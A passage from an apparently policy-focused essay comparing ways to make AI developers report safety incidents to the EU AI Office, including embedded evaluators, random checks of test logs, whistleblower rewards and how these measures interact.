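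Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, welcomes the agreements and considers the four organisations credible, but argues that access tailored to each study falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. On the published terms, he seems to be right. OpenAI gives its assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the evaluation, whereas METR's position at Anthropic is closer to an employee's.

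Critics have raised three further problems:

- The companies control the arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that it is voluntary, and that the developers still largely decide what evaluators see and investigate.
- Some evaluators have other business with the developer. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that firms with significant commercial ties should not do this work.
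- The teams are small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

Krell's objection is correct if the aim is to review everything. But six people who can choose what to examine may deter concealment, because managers can't predict which results they will read. The first two problems would need a legal solution, such as a law that makes access compulsory and lets a regulator approve the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. McKernon and colleagues prefer to keep such work inside government, and cite the credit-rating agencies whose judgements contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. But the AI Office would probably need years to recruit enough specialists,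 so it may have to rely on outsiders for now.

### Random checks and rewards for whistleblowers

The last arrangement raises the chance that someone discovers a developer has withheld information. Announced tests are easy to prepare for. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software could recognise a test. The deception emerged after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. McKernon and colleagues put the fine at $4.3 billion.

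The AI Office could apply the same idea to records. Twice a year, it might pick five of the previous 26 weeks at random and ask each developer for all of its test logs from those weeks. If the near miss with the hospital passwords left traces in only one week, the Office would have a 19% chance of choosing that week. In the earlier example, a dozen employees, each with a 1% chance of reporting the episode, gave an 11% chance of discovery. Together, the log requests and employee reports would give about a 28% chance of discovery, slightly above the 25% at which reporting became the better choice for a company that feared only the loss of contracts.

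A formal request must state its purpose, but checking whether a developer tracks serious incidents would probably be a sufficient one. Developers would object that thousands of pages of raw logs contain trade secrets and customers' data that have nothing to do with safety. Officials could reduce the risk of exposing this information by reading the logs at the company and copying only what they need. A harder problem is that officials would have to recognise a near miss in the logs, and a developer could avoid creating the relevant record.

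Rewards could make employees more likely to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion in total. The EU's whistleblower law protects people from retaliation but doesn't provide rewards. If a reward raised each employee's chance of reporting from 1% to 3%, the chance that at least one of the dozen reported would rise from 11% to 31%, even without random checks.

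Money can also tempt an employee to exaggerate, or to wait until a small problem grows and could bring a larger fine and reward. The SEC's rules partly address the temptation to wait. Someone who reports internally first keeps their place in line for a reward if they contact the SEC within 120 days, so they can give the company a chance to act without losing out. In an AI scheme, the AI Office would also have to offer fixed payments for valuable warnings, because a near miss that breaks only the Code leads to no fine, and a reward based on a percentage of the fine would be zero.

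### The six compared

The hospital passwords are a useful test, because the AI Act requires no incident report and few people know what happened.

| Arrangement | Main obstacle it removes | Who sees the secrets | Would the AI Office learn of the hospital passwords? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that permit reports | Contracts | The regulator | Only if the developer or an evaluator wants to report |
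| Explained redactions | Fear of leaks | Nobody outside, unless an investigator obtains the full text | Probably not, since the episode need not appear in a published document |
| Clearing house | Fear of leaks | The coordinator, which receives no training secrets | Perhaps, if someone sends a warning and the rules let the coordinator forward it |
| Protection from penalties | Commercial interest | The regulator | More likely, if the developer fears a fine for careless testing |
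| Outside inspection | Commercial interest | Inspectors or evaluators | Only if they find it and may pass it on |
| Random checks and rewards | Commercial interest | The regulator | More likely than not only if the odds are well above those in the example |

The first three rules take little effort to adopt and make honest reporting easier, but they barely affect a developer that has decided to hide something. The last two can affect such a developer, but they let more people see its records. Protection from penalties is between the two groups in effectiveness, because it persuades only companies that think discovery is reasonably likely.

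### Combinations that work against each other

Random checks and protection from penalties support each other only if developers must claim protection before the weeks to be checked are drawn. A developer then has to decide while it still faces the risk of discovery. If it could claim protection after the Commission announced a check, it would have good reason to wait and see whether it was selected.

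Rewards based on a percentage of the fine conflict with that protection. Suppose an engineer warns her managers about the hospital passwords, and the company reports the problem promptly and avoids a fine. The engineer did what the regulator would want but receives nothing, so the next engineer may go straight to the AI Office. A fixed payment for an internal warning that leads to a report would solve this.

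A clearing house has a similar conflict with enforcement. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems work well for both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because the two aims require opposite designs. If the AI Office used a developer's voluntary warnings to decide whose logs to check, a developer that sent many warnings would face more checks than one that sent none. The AI Office would therefore have to choose developers at random, and the officials who run the selection should not see the clearing house's reports, except those about dangers serious enough to require immediate action.

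Evaluators inside a company depend on the trust of its staff. If they could earn a reward for reporting what engineers told them informally, engineers would stop talking to them that way. The SEC excludes a company's auditors from its rewards, with some exceptions, and an AI scheme could exclude evaluators in the same way. Evaluators who find an imminent danger should still be free to warn a regulator without payment, as the standard contract term would allow.

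Stricter inspection also gives developers more reason to run fewer tests and keep fewer records, so random checks need to come with a minimum standard for testing and record-keeping. That standard would limit the zero-retention promises that some customers and evaluators now receive, and it would increase the number of sensitive records that could be stolen.
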